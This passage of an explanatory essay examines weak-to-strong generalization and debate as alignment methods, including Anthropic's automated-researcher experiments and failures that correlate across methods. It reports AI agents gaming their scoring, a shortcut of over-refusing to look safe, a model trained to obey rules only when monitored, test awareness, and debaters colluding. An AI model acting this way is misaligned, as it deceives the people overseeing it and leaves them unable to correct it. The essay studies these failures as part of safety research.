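The assumption that the student can learn the truth is harder to drop. Suppose there are only two questions. The student can give any number as its answer to the first, but always answers 0 to the second. If we plot each pair of answers as a point on a graph, with the first answer on the horizontal axis, everything the student can learn lies on that axis.

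The supervisor's labels, 0 and 1, form the point (0, 1). Training takes the student to the closest point on the axis, (0, 0), whatever the truth is. The table shows the total squared error on the two questions under two possible truths.

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the first case, the truth lies on the axis, and the student's error falls by exactly 1, as the theorem guarantees. In the second case, the truth lies off the axis, and the student's error is four times the supervisor's. The labels, the trained student and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so no measurement that uses only these could distinguish the two cases.

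Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for cases where the student cannot learn the truth exactly. It adds error terms to the bound, one of which is proportional to √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could achieve. The bound is still useful when ε is tiny, but it is useless in the second row of the table, where ε is 4. To find ε, a developer would have to train the student on correct labels and measure its remaining error against correct answers. PGR requires the same ceiling measurement.

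The molecule experiments show that this matters in practice, though only slightly in that case. For one property, lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), the researchers trained the same strong model on labels from eight different supervisors. If the error terms were zero, each student's error would be at most its supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, exceeding that limit by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases. The calculation was still useful for ranking the students, since the one with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. But it requires the supervisor's true error, which the researchers had to measure against known answers.

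They also had the better model supervise the worse one. The graph of gain against disagreement became a mirror image, with disagreement measuring how much accuracy the student lost instead of how much it gained. We should expect this, because a student that disagrees with a nearly perfect supervisor is usually wrong.

The larger model is not always the better one. In another simulation, Charikar and colleagues gave both models much less data for their original training. The larger network learned worse internal features than the smaller one, and disagreement again measured a loss. A developer who assumed the larger model was stronger would have mistaken that loss for an improvement.

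Burns and colleagues similarly assume that a superhuman model has some concept, such as honesty, that extends to new cases in the way people would want if they understood everything the model does. They also assume the concept is natural enough for the model that training can bring it out. If the nearest thing the model can easily learn is "what a careful expert would say", training on human labels might teach it that instead. The model would then improve on the labels wherever raters had been careless, but it would also repeat every mistake that careful experts share.

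### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

The usual experiment also gives the supervisor an advantage, because the supervisor labels the same kind of data it was trained on. People who supervise superhuman models will often have to judge things unlike anything they have seen.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. The supervisor, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, labeled photographs damaged in 19 ways, such as by blur, frost or digital noise. A stronger vision model then trained on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the stronger model did worse than its supervisor.

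In one version of the experiment, the supervisor recognized 9.6% of images with a glass-like blur, and the student recognized only 7.8%. The same student reached 31.8% when trained on correct labels, so the weak labels failed to bring out much of its ability. With changes in brightness, which are much milder, the student scored 43.7%, compared with its supervisor's 40.6%. A developer without the correct answers would have no direct way to tell in which case the student had improved on its supervisor.

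Jeon and colleagues also propose a solution, called RAVEN, which uses several supervisors and needs no correct answers:

1. Train several weak supervisors from different random starting points.
2. Train the student at first only on examples where they all agree.
3. Bring in the remaining examples, and let training adjust how much weight each supervisor's labels get, along with the student itself. Supervisors whose labels fit the student's predictions better gain weight.

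The researchers tested RAVEN on wildlife-camera photos from new places, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. Ordinary weak-to-strong training had an average PGR of 1.8%. A plain average of three supervisors raised it to 10.4%, and RAVEN raised it to 16.1%. On the damaged photographs, RAVEN's students beat their supervisors on 17 of the 19 kinds of damage, though often by a fraction of a percentage point.

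RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though it had no information about which one that was. The supervisors had been about equally accurate on familiar data, so testing them on that data would not have identified the best one. This is evidence that a strong model can do some of the checking itself.

But Jeon and colleagues' explanation of why RAVEN works assumes that the supervisors' combined predictions are close to those of the best supervisor. The student first learns the combined predictions, and the supervisor closest to them then gains weight. If two of three supervisors shared a bias, the combined predictions would lean towards it, and RAVEN would probably give the least weight to the supervisor without it. To check whether the assumption held, developers would have to know which supervisor was best.

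Choosing a technique is also still difficult. Jeon and colleagues compared RAVEN with other methods, including one that combines several supervisors using Bayesian statistics. That method did slightly better than a plain average in one test of training on preferences, but it made the student worse than its supervisor on every text-classification test. RAVEN did best in most of the comparisons and may well be a safer choice, but the evidence again consists of scores against known answers. The PGR of 0.97 that Anthropic reported for its Claude agents in 2026 also depends on known answers.

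### Conditions that refer to the truth

Other theories avoid the assumption of convexity, but they also describe the conditions for success in terms of the right answer.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent the correct concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pre-training, the model's original training on general data, gives the student a different starting direction, and the supervisor's labels point in a third. The student can outperform its supervisor if its starting direction is close enough to the correct one and the supervisor's direction is at least partly aligned with it. The student improves at first, then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

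The proof guarantees success only if the student starts close enough to the correct direction, and the limit depends on the network. For three common types, it ranges from about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees. In simulations, the student succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. In either case, a developer would have to know the correct direction to measure the angle.

Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of snapshots of real language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones began to succeed fairly abruptly, and success correlated with how clearly the model represented high-level concepts as directions in its internal activity. Developers could eventually check for this before using weak labels, as a warning sign that the training might fail. But the researchers established the link on tasks with known answers, and the check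 would only help if the link also held on tasks without them.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar result by a different method. They study small networks that learn to predict rewards, and prove that the student finds the right feature if the supervisor is already almost aligned with it and pre-training has narrowed the search to a small region that contains it. How closely the supervisor matches the true reward limits the student's guaranteed accuracy.

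Their theorem also specifies how many steps to train the student so that it learns the task without losing its other abilities. In principle, researchers could use this number to decide when to stop training without having correct answers. However, it depends on the size of the region that pre-training has picked out and on the supervisor's accuracy. Researchers can set both in a mathematical model, but nobody knows them for a large language model and a task that people cannot check.

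There is also no agreed list of conditions for weak-to-strong training to succeed. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) surveys theories that give quite different explanations for success. In one, the student does well because its internal representations are similar to the target model's. In another, the student fits the flawed labels closely, but the structure of the data means that this does little harm. A developer relying on theory would first have to decide which theory applied.

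Burns and colleagues list some signs of good generalization that developers might measure without knowing the correct answers. The student should be able to disagree with its supervisor, give consistent answers, and need only a small change to bring out the desired behaviour. A student that fails such a test probably has something wrong with it, but passing is weaker evidence. EleutherAI had a student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. This did not consistently help, and the group points out that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever came most naturally to it, even if that had nothing to do with the original task. Its answers might then be very consistent but still wrong.

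In 2023, Burns and colleagues left open whether anyone could reliably estimate a student's errors without labels. Researchers have since found conditions under which this is possible, but a developer would need some knowledge of the truth to establish that those conditions hold.

### The leap of faith

Developers take Leike's "leap of faith" when they apply a technique that has worked on tasks with known answers to a task they cannot evaluate. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike worries in particular that a superhuman model would probably understand when this is happening, which makes it a natural point for the model to turn on its developers. As with Radhakrishnan's cryptography proposal, good results on checkable tasks would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves on other tasks. The theorems above describe students that move towards their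 labels, and none of them covers a student that behaves well only while someone can check.

Leike notes that developers might still check a few of the difficult cases by extremely expensive means. A team of specialists might spend weeks on a single answer. This would be far too slow to provide training labels, but an audit needs far fewer cases. If a student gave unacceptable answers 3% of the time, a random sample of 100 answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If developers choose the sample after the student has answered, the student cannot behave well only on the answers they will check.

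Even so, the specialists must be able to establish the right answer given enough time. If they share the mistake in the original labels, they will approve a student that has learned it. EleutherAI makes the same point about superhuman models, arguing that developers need a "validation set" based on something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 answers also provides little assurance if one bad answer in 1,000 could do serious harm.

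Besides catching failures, a modest supply of correct answers might help extract what a student model has learned. In a 2023 experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the students' internal activity. It averaged 78% accuracy on a group of language tasks. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on models without the weak-label training, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. The students had evidently learned something from the weak labels that their own answers did not fully show, and extracting it took correct labels.

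Leike also suggests that weak-to-strong training could reduce the number of human judgments that scalable oversight needs, or supply the second model for the cross-checks described earlier. Developers would still need a way to decide which model was right when the two models disagreed.

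## What happened when AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods

Weak-to-strong methods can improve very quickly when researchers have correct answers to test them against. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 came up with training methods, tested them and used the scores to decide what to try next (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

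### The search

The agents' main task was to train a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The student was an open Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its teacher was an older Qwen model with half a billion. The agents had no access to the correct labels. To test a method, an agent trained a student and sent the student's predictions to a server, which held the labels and returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, and they shared their results and code.

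Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day would work 112 hours in seven days, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can do a lot of this research cheaply than that they achieve more per hour.

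Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Anthropic thinks that trying many ideas may make up for poor judgement about which are promising, and that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. This is plausible for a task where a server can identify a bad idea within hours.

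The researchers report no run in which the agents worked without PGR scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this feedback. The feedback did affect the final figure, because the agents chose between methods using the same test questions that produced it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. If a method's true PGR were 0.80 and chance typically moved each score by 0.04, the best of 100 runs would probably score about 0.90. The 0.97 may therefore be somewhat too high, but this kind of luck could hardly explain a rise from 0.23.

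### A method that uses no correct labels

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.93 on the chat task. Its steps use the teacher's labels and the student's own knowledge, but no correct labels:

1. Before any fine-tuning, show the student each pair of replies in both orders and record its internal activity.
2. Train a simple classifier to find a pattern in that activity that reverses when the replies swap places, as a judgement about which is better should. The classifier can sort the pairs into two groups but can't tell which group means "the first reply is better", so choose the reading that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
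3. Give each pair a high weight if the classifier and the teacher confidently agree about it, and a very low weight if they disagree.
4. Draw a training set according to these weights and fine-tune the student on it once, using the teacher's labels.
5. Make small random changes to the student and keep moving in the direction that makes its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
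6. Do all this with 16 different random starting points and average the answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Step 5 scores each answer with a simple formula. If p is the probability the student gives to reply A being better, and q is the probability it gives to reply B being better when they appear in the other order, then:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

A student that gives A 90% and B 10% in both orders scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But a student that consistently gives 90% to the worse reply also scores 0.8. The formula rewards consistency, so the student has to learn which reply is better from the teacher's labels.

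Correct labels affected this method only through the search. The agents used them to learn that this combination of steps worked better than others, and probably to settle details such as the number of starting points.

### Mathematics, code and a larger model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

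The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and production data on which replies people found helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which is within random variation. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had scored 0.78 on the original chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may still do better at this scale.

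The method they tried corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better than reply B, and its labels are right 70% of the time. If the student gives B a 90% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives B a combined probability of about 79%, so the label changes to B. If the student gives B only 52%, A still has a probability of about 68%, so the label doesn't change.

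In the Sonnet 4 trial, the model's leanings were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had it choose between A and B in a single token and haven't yet tried letting it reason first.

A developer could notice weak leanings from the probabilities alone, without an answer key. The failure on code would be harder to spot, because a student can lean strongly towards wrong answers.

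### Shortcuts that passed the test

The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways when the researchers tried to stop them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught and concluded that people still need to inspect the methods and results of automated researchers.

The mathematics and code data also contained patterns that a method could exploit. In the mathematics data, for example, the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so a method could get a high PGR by favouring common answers, without learning from the teacher or using the student's knowledge.

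Researchers usually look for such shortcuts by testing on data from a different source. Wen and colleagues tested on problems from another mathematics competition and on harder programming problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data passed these tests too, evidently because the new problems had similar patterns. If most of the solvers who supply candidate answers are competent, the most common answer will usually be right in either competition. On research questions where most people make the same mistake, choosing the most common answer would select that mistake.

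This would happen even if the server's labels were perfectly accurate. The test correctly measures performance on the new problems, but a developer who wants to use the method elsewhere also has to assume that the result carries over. So the check on a weak-to-strong method can itself depend on generalization.

Because of these shortcuts, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search and kept mathematics and code for testing the methods afterwards. They recommend that future agents search across several fields and datasets, and that researchers then test the results on new ones. This should catch more shortcuts, but it requires correct labels for every dataset.

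### The August follow-up

A second experiment, published in August 2026, used a broader set of checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to behave better. Each team worked on one of ten problems, such as deception, reward hacking or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false).

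The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if any of them failed to improve. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. The researchers also hid one benchmark per problem from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They selected some methods for further testing, and the gains from these held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

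The researchers also audited the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and then judges the conversations. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every problem and conversation length. Petri was a more independent check than the hidden benchmarks, because nobody had used it to choose the methods tested, whereas the researchers had used the benchmarks to help pick a method from among the leaders.

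The variety of benchmarks seems to have been important. In one experiment, the agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it was processing, but they received scores from only one benchmark. Their method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second and made the model worse on a third (−12%), but it closed 69% on the benchmark that the main study had kept hidden for this problem. A researcher who relied on that hidden benchmark alone would have approved a method that failed on two related benchmarks.

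For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues also compared the search scores with Petri's ratings, which run from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. They ranked the methods by search score and audited four from different parts of the ranking.

| Model | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
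| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already showed almost all of the improvement found in the audit. After that, the agents kept raising their benchmark scores, but their audit results improved little. The benchmarks may have stopped providing useful information, or such small models may already have been about as safe as this amount of training could make them. The researchers also think the gains may only have slowed. Four methods per problem are too few to decide between these explanations.

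The follow-up makes the failure in April look less inevitable. Agents that must satisfy several different checks can find methods that also work on new tests and larger models. But nearly all of these methods trained a model on its own outputs and labels computed by simple rules, with no weak teacher. Every problem also already had good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

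One part of the study came closer to supervising a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is impressive, given that the April trial had found no clear gain at this scale. However, Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search, so Petri was no longer a separate check here.

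The result of a similar run on a 32-billion-parameter model depended heavily on what the researchers chose to check. The highest-scoring version got 48 points, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. They had expected agents to find this shortcut, since refusing more is an easy way to look safe, and had added a check for it in advance. Every other version that scored above 22 failed the same check, so the best version they accepted scored 22.

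### Searching with labels and working without them

Agents may find it much harder to make progress when no server can score their ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each paper. The agents did all the programming without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results.

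AI reviewers did give these agents feedback, including many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions, and the questions differed from the weak-to-strong task in ways besides lacking a score. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

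Developers may not need correct labels to use a method, even if agents need them to find it. The six-step method above could run on a task where nobody knows the answers, as long as a weak teacher can label the examples. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many fields could train agents to judge "fuzzier" work, such as a model's plan for a research project. A limited supply of correct labels could then help with a much larger range of tasks.

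The April experiment leaves this possibility open, because the researchers had an answer key for every task they used to test the methods. It also gives some idea of the risk, since the second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but did harm on code. A developer who had seen only the mathematics result might have expected the method to help with code too. In other work published by Anthropic, researchers built datasets to imitate three difficulties of supervising tasks beyond human ability. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy tasks, and none did reliably well on all three.

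*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives two ways to justify relying on a method in such cases. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalize to predict the result, or they could get better at evaluating the task itself, perhaps with scalable oversight. The second would make weak-to-strong training depend on a method like debate to confirm it had worked. This might still save effort, since developers could train on an easier task and use debate only to check the finished model's answers on the harder one.

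## Whether the shared needs amount to a single point of failure

When Burns and colleagues warned about correlated assumptions, in an appendix to their 2023 paper, they added that it is often unclear which problems a plan tries to solve and which it assumes will not get in the way. They therefore listed the main assumptions behind their own plan:

- Newly pretrained models are not deceptive.
- The concepts that weak labels bring out can withstand heavy optimization, or don't need to.
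- Concepts such as honesty come naturally to the model.
- AI improves gradually enough for developers to use somewhat superhuman models to finish solving the problem.
- Moderately superhuman models are good enough to do that.
- Developers don't have to settle hard questions about human values first.

Debate shares some of weak-to-strong training's needs. Buhl and colleagues assume that their agent is not extremely superhuman, and they keep it away from questions of value. They also need a judge model that still works when debaters train against it, much as Burns and colleagues need robust concepts. But Buhl and colleagues don't assume that the model is honest at the start. The two plans share perhaps half of the listed needs, so some events would probably hurt both, but the overlap doesn't show that any one event would make both fail.

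### Seven conditions for failure

In October 2025, Dung and Mai made this kind of comparison more systematic by asking whether each of seven alignment methods would have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions. One condition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. The table gives their answers for debate and weak-to-strong training, with their reasons.

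| Condition | Could debate fail? | Could weak-to-strong training fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay much for safety | Unclear: debate costs more than current methods | No: it uses standard training |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes: people may be unable to follow the debate | Yes: today's model may be too weak to label for the next one |
| Models become deceptive early in training | No: debate can expose deception | Yes: the model can pretend during training |
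| AI systems collude | Yes: the debaters may work together against the judge | Yes: more than one AI takes part |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes: nothing in debate prevents it | Yes: nothing in the method prevents it |
| Judging is not much easier than doing | Yes: the judge can't tell which debater is right | Yes: people can't give accurate feedback |
| Good behaviour in training generalizes badly | Yes: honesty may not carry over | Yes: the model may behave well only in training |

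All five conditions that threaten debate also threaten weak-to-strong training, and so does a sixth, early deception. By this measure, the two are a poor combination. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In their table, only bad generalization from training threatens both of these methods.

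The ratings are based on judgement, not measurement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text and table don't always match. In iterated amplification, for example, a person splits a task into parts for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai write that deception and collusion are possible with this method, but their table rates it as free of both.

Debate and weak-to-strong training can also share a need but fail under different conditions. If AI improved slowly but eventually went far beyond human ability, people might be unable to judge debates, while each model could still label data for the next. If AI jumped suddenly to a level people could still follow, they might still be able to judge debates, but the previous model might be too weak to label data for the new one. Two debaters can collude in any debate, but a student in weak-to-strong training has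 no AI supervisor to collude with if people supply the weak labels.

### How much a common cause matters

A second safeguard adds less protection the more its failures correlate with the first's. Dung and Mai illustrate the two extremes with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

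For cases in between, engineers separate out the common cause, an event that defeats several safeguards at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, describes this approach for two protective barriers. Let c be the probability of the common cause, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each barrier fails for its own reasons when the common cause is absent. Then:

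probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Suppose debate and weak-to-strong training each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose a common cause defeats both 5% of the time. For each method's total to stay at 10%, each must fail about 5.3% of the time when the common cause is absent. If those remaining failures are independent, both methods fail about 5.3% of the time, with 5% due to the common cause and less than 0.3% due to coincidence. Joint failure is then about five times as likely, even though each method is as reliable as before. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness could not bring the joint failure rate below 5%.

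A shared "yes" in Dung and Mai's table means only that each method might fail, so it doesn't imply anything this bad. Suppose the shared condition still occurs 5% of the time but gives each method an independent 50% chance of failing. If each method's total failure rate stays at 10%, both fail about 1.8% of the time. We can't tell from the table whether 1.8% or 5.3% is closer to the truth.

### The same word for different needs

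A shared need is a single point of failure only if both methods need the same kind of generalization or verification, losing it breaks both, and no other check reveals the problem in time.

The argument that each method needs both generalization and verification does not show that a single failure would break both methods. Debate needs verification throughout training, because the judge's verdicts are the rewards. Weak-to-strong training needs it mainly to choose a technique and to check the finished student. A judge biased toward long critiques, like the one in the DeepMind study, would give debaters bad rewards but would not affect a student whose labels came from another source.

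The two methods also need different kinds of generalization. Weak-to-strong training needs the student to generalize beyond the mistakes in its supervisor's labels. A student that copies all those mistakes does no harm to debaters who never trained on the labels. Debate needs a judge model that can predict human verdicts on new debates, but a weak-to-strong student can do well without one. So the fact that both methods need generalization doesn't imply that they would fail together.

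The two methods do share some narrower needs, though. Developers who use either one have to rely on results from fields where people can check the answers, and they need the model to keep behaving well where people can't. They may also build both methods from AI models with the same blind spots.

### Results that don't carry over

A company might test both methods on mathematics, find that both do well, and then use them to train models that give research advice.

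Debate could fail because judges are easier to mislead about a research plan than about a proof they can follow. Training would then reward bad plans that sound convincing. Weak-to-strong training could fail because the student has strong, mostly correct leanings about mathematics but only weak ones about research. The student would then learn its raters' mistakes. In Anthropic's production trial, Claude Sonnet 4's leanings were similarly too weak to correct its labels.

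There is some evidence that success in checkable fields carries over only partly to open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. But when the reward came from checking answers, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off, whatever the prompts were. The experiment measured how much models improved at single replies, not how often judges or students were wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about debate or weak-to-strong training.

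The two methods share a weakness here, but it is often not a single point of failure, because both could fail and still make different mistakes. Debate would tend to favour plans that are easy to defend, and weak-to-strong training plans that raters liked at first sight. If the methods disagreed about a plan, the company would know that at least one of them was wrong.

The shared needs become a single point of failure if the same people supply both the debate verdicts and the weak labels. If these people all underestimate how often a promising small experiment fails at a larger scale, the judge model learns this mistake from their verdicts and the student learns it from their labels. Both methods then recommend the same bad plans, so the company sees no disagreement between them.

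### Models that make the same mistakes

The common cause may also lie in the models that developers use for both methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are and how this affects oversight. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

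similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of questions. If they agree on 80% instead, their similarity score is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

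Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

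Greater similarity between supervisor and student also went with smaller gains from weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the correlation between similarity and the student's improvement was −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models shrank it to −0.35, so similarity matters less than the first figure suggests. It still matters partly because weak supervisors can correctly answer some questions that their students can't, and a supervisor more like its student would have fewer such answers to pass on. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels, students trained on the weak labels were right 42.2% of the time.

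Similar mistakes across models could therefore weaken both debate and weak-to-strong training, and models' mistakes seem to be growing more similar. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. But Goel and colleagues measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, found correlations rather than causes, and didn't test debate.

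Other studies suggest that models' errors can overlap heavily. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote often failed even when a model had the right answer, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of people. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong.

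Both methods could fail, for example, if every leading model had learned the same statistical mistake from published papers. In a debate, Alice would rely on the mistake, Bob would not object because he believes it too, and the judge would accept the argument. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels would contain the mistake, and the student would have no contrary belief to correct it. Holding a debate about the student's answer wouldn't help, because the debaters would share the mistake. All of this could happen without any attempt at deception, and the developer would mistake the agreement for success.

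People's errors overlap too, which limits how much it would help to use people as judges or supervisors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

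Different models can still be useful checks on each other. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models of the same size from different families were as good at checking each other's answers as a much stronger model was, according to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026). On trivia questions, a stronger checker did better. A developer could also discover the statistical mistake by running an experiment whose result depended on it. Shared blind spots are most dangerous when every available model has them and no real-world test would quickly reveal them.

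### A model that knows where checking stops

Both methods would also be at risk if a model behaved well only where it expected someone to catch bad behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) showed how fairly ordinary training can strengthen this tendency.

Researchers gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, the goal of helping as many people as possible, taught it to treat rules as a means to an end, and taught it how oversight works. They didn't show it any examples of behaving differently when nobody was watching. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful. In one task, the rule was to push customers towards a paid plan, although the free plan always suited them better. They monitored every training session, and the model could find this out from a file, so a model that always obeyed would earn the same reward as one that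 obeyed only when monitored.

Before this training, the model followed the rules more often when monitored than when unmonitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the task. Afterwards, the difference was 43 to 95 points. The rewards contained no mistakes, so a better judge would not have prevented the increase.

The result depends on goals and beliefs the researchers put into the model. A model without them showed no effect in two of the three tasks and only some in the third, where it seemed to be following policy rather than reasoning about oversight. One other model showed the full result and a second showed part of it, but the Nemotron models did not show it. The experiment shows what training can do to a model with these goals and beliefs, but gives little evidence about how many models have them.

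Current models do have one of the necessary abilities, which is telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which doesn't show that a model would consider the question unprompted or act on its answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying "this is a test" had little effect on models' behaviour, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

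Even so, this ability makes good test results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes hacking challenges in which the researchers planted an easier target that was off limits. On the hardest challenges, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test and counts the results as some evidence of generalization, but it says readers should weigh them alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

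A model that acted on this knowledge could defeat both methods by not pointing out flaws in debates about research advice and by doing well as a weak-to-strong student only on tasks with known answers.

If the developer used the same model for both methods, neither would be likely to expose the other's failure. Bob can recognize an uncheckable question as easily as Alice can, and so can a reward model trained from a copy of that model. The continued training that Buhl and colleagues propose would help only where the judge could recognize bad work. A critic from another model family might notice careless sabotage, though perhaps not skilful sabotage by a much more capable model.

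A model that treats monitored and unmonitored cases differently, if one exists, comes closest to a single point of failure for debate and weak-to-strong training. Developers would then need evidence from outside both methods, such as expert audits of answers chosen at random after the model has given them, or signs of the different treatment in the model's internal workings.

### Two disputed ratings

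Dung and Mai say that weak-to-strong training depends on judging being easier than doing, but in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposes using generalization in cases where judging is not easier.

Dung and Mai give the same reason as they do for ordinary human feedback, that people who can't judge an answer will give inaccurate feedback. But weak-to-strong training is meant to work with inaccurate feedback. In the 2023 experiments, the small supervisor model only supplied its own answers as labels and never judged the student's work. A person could do the same for a task that is as hard to judge as to do, provided the student can learn to do the task well despite the mistakes in the person's answers.

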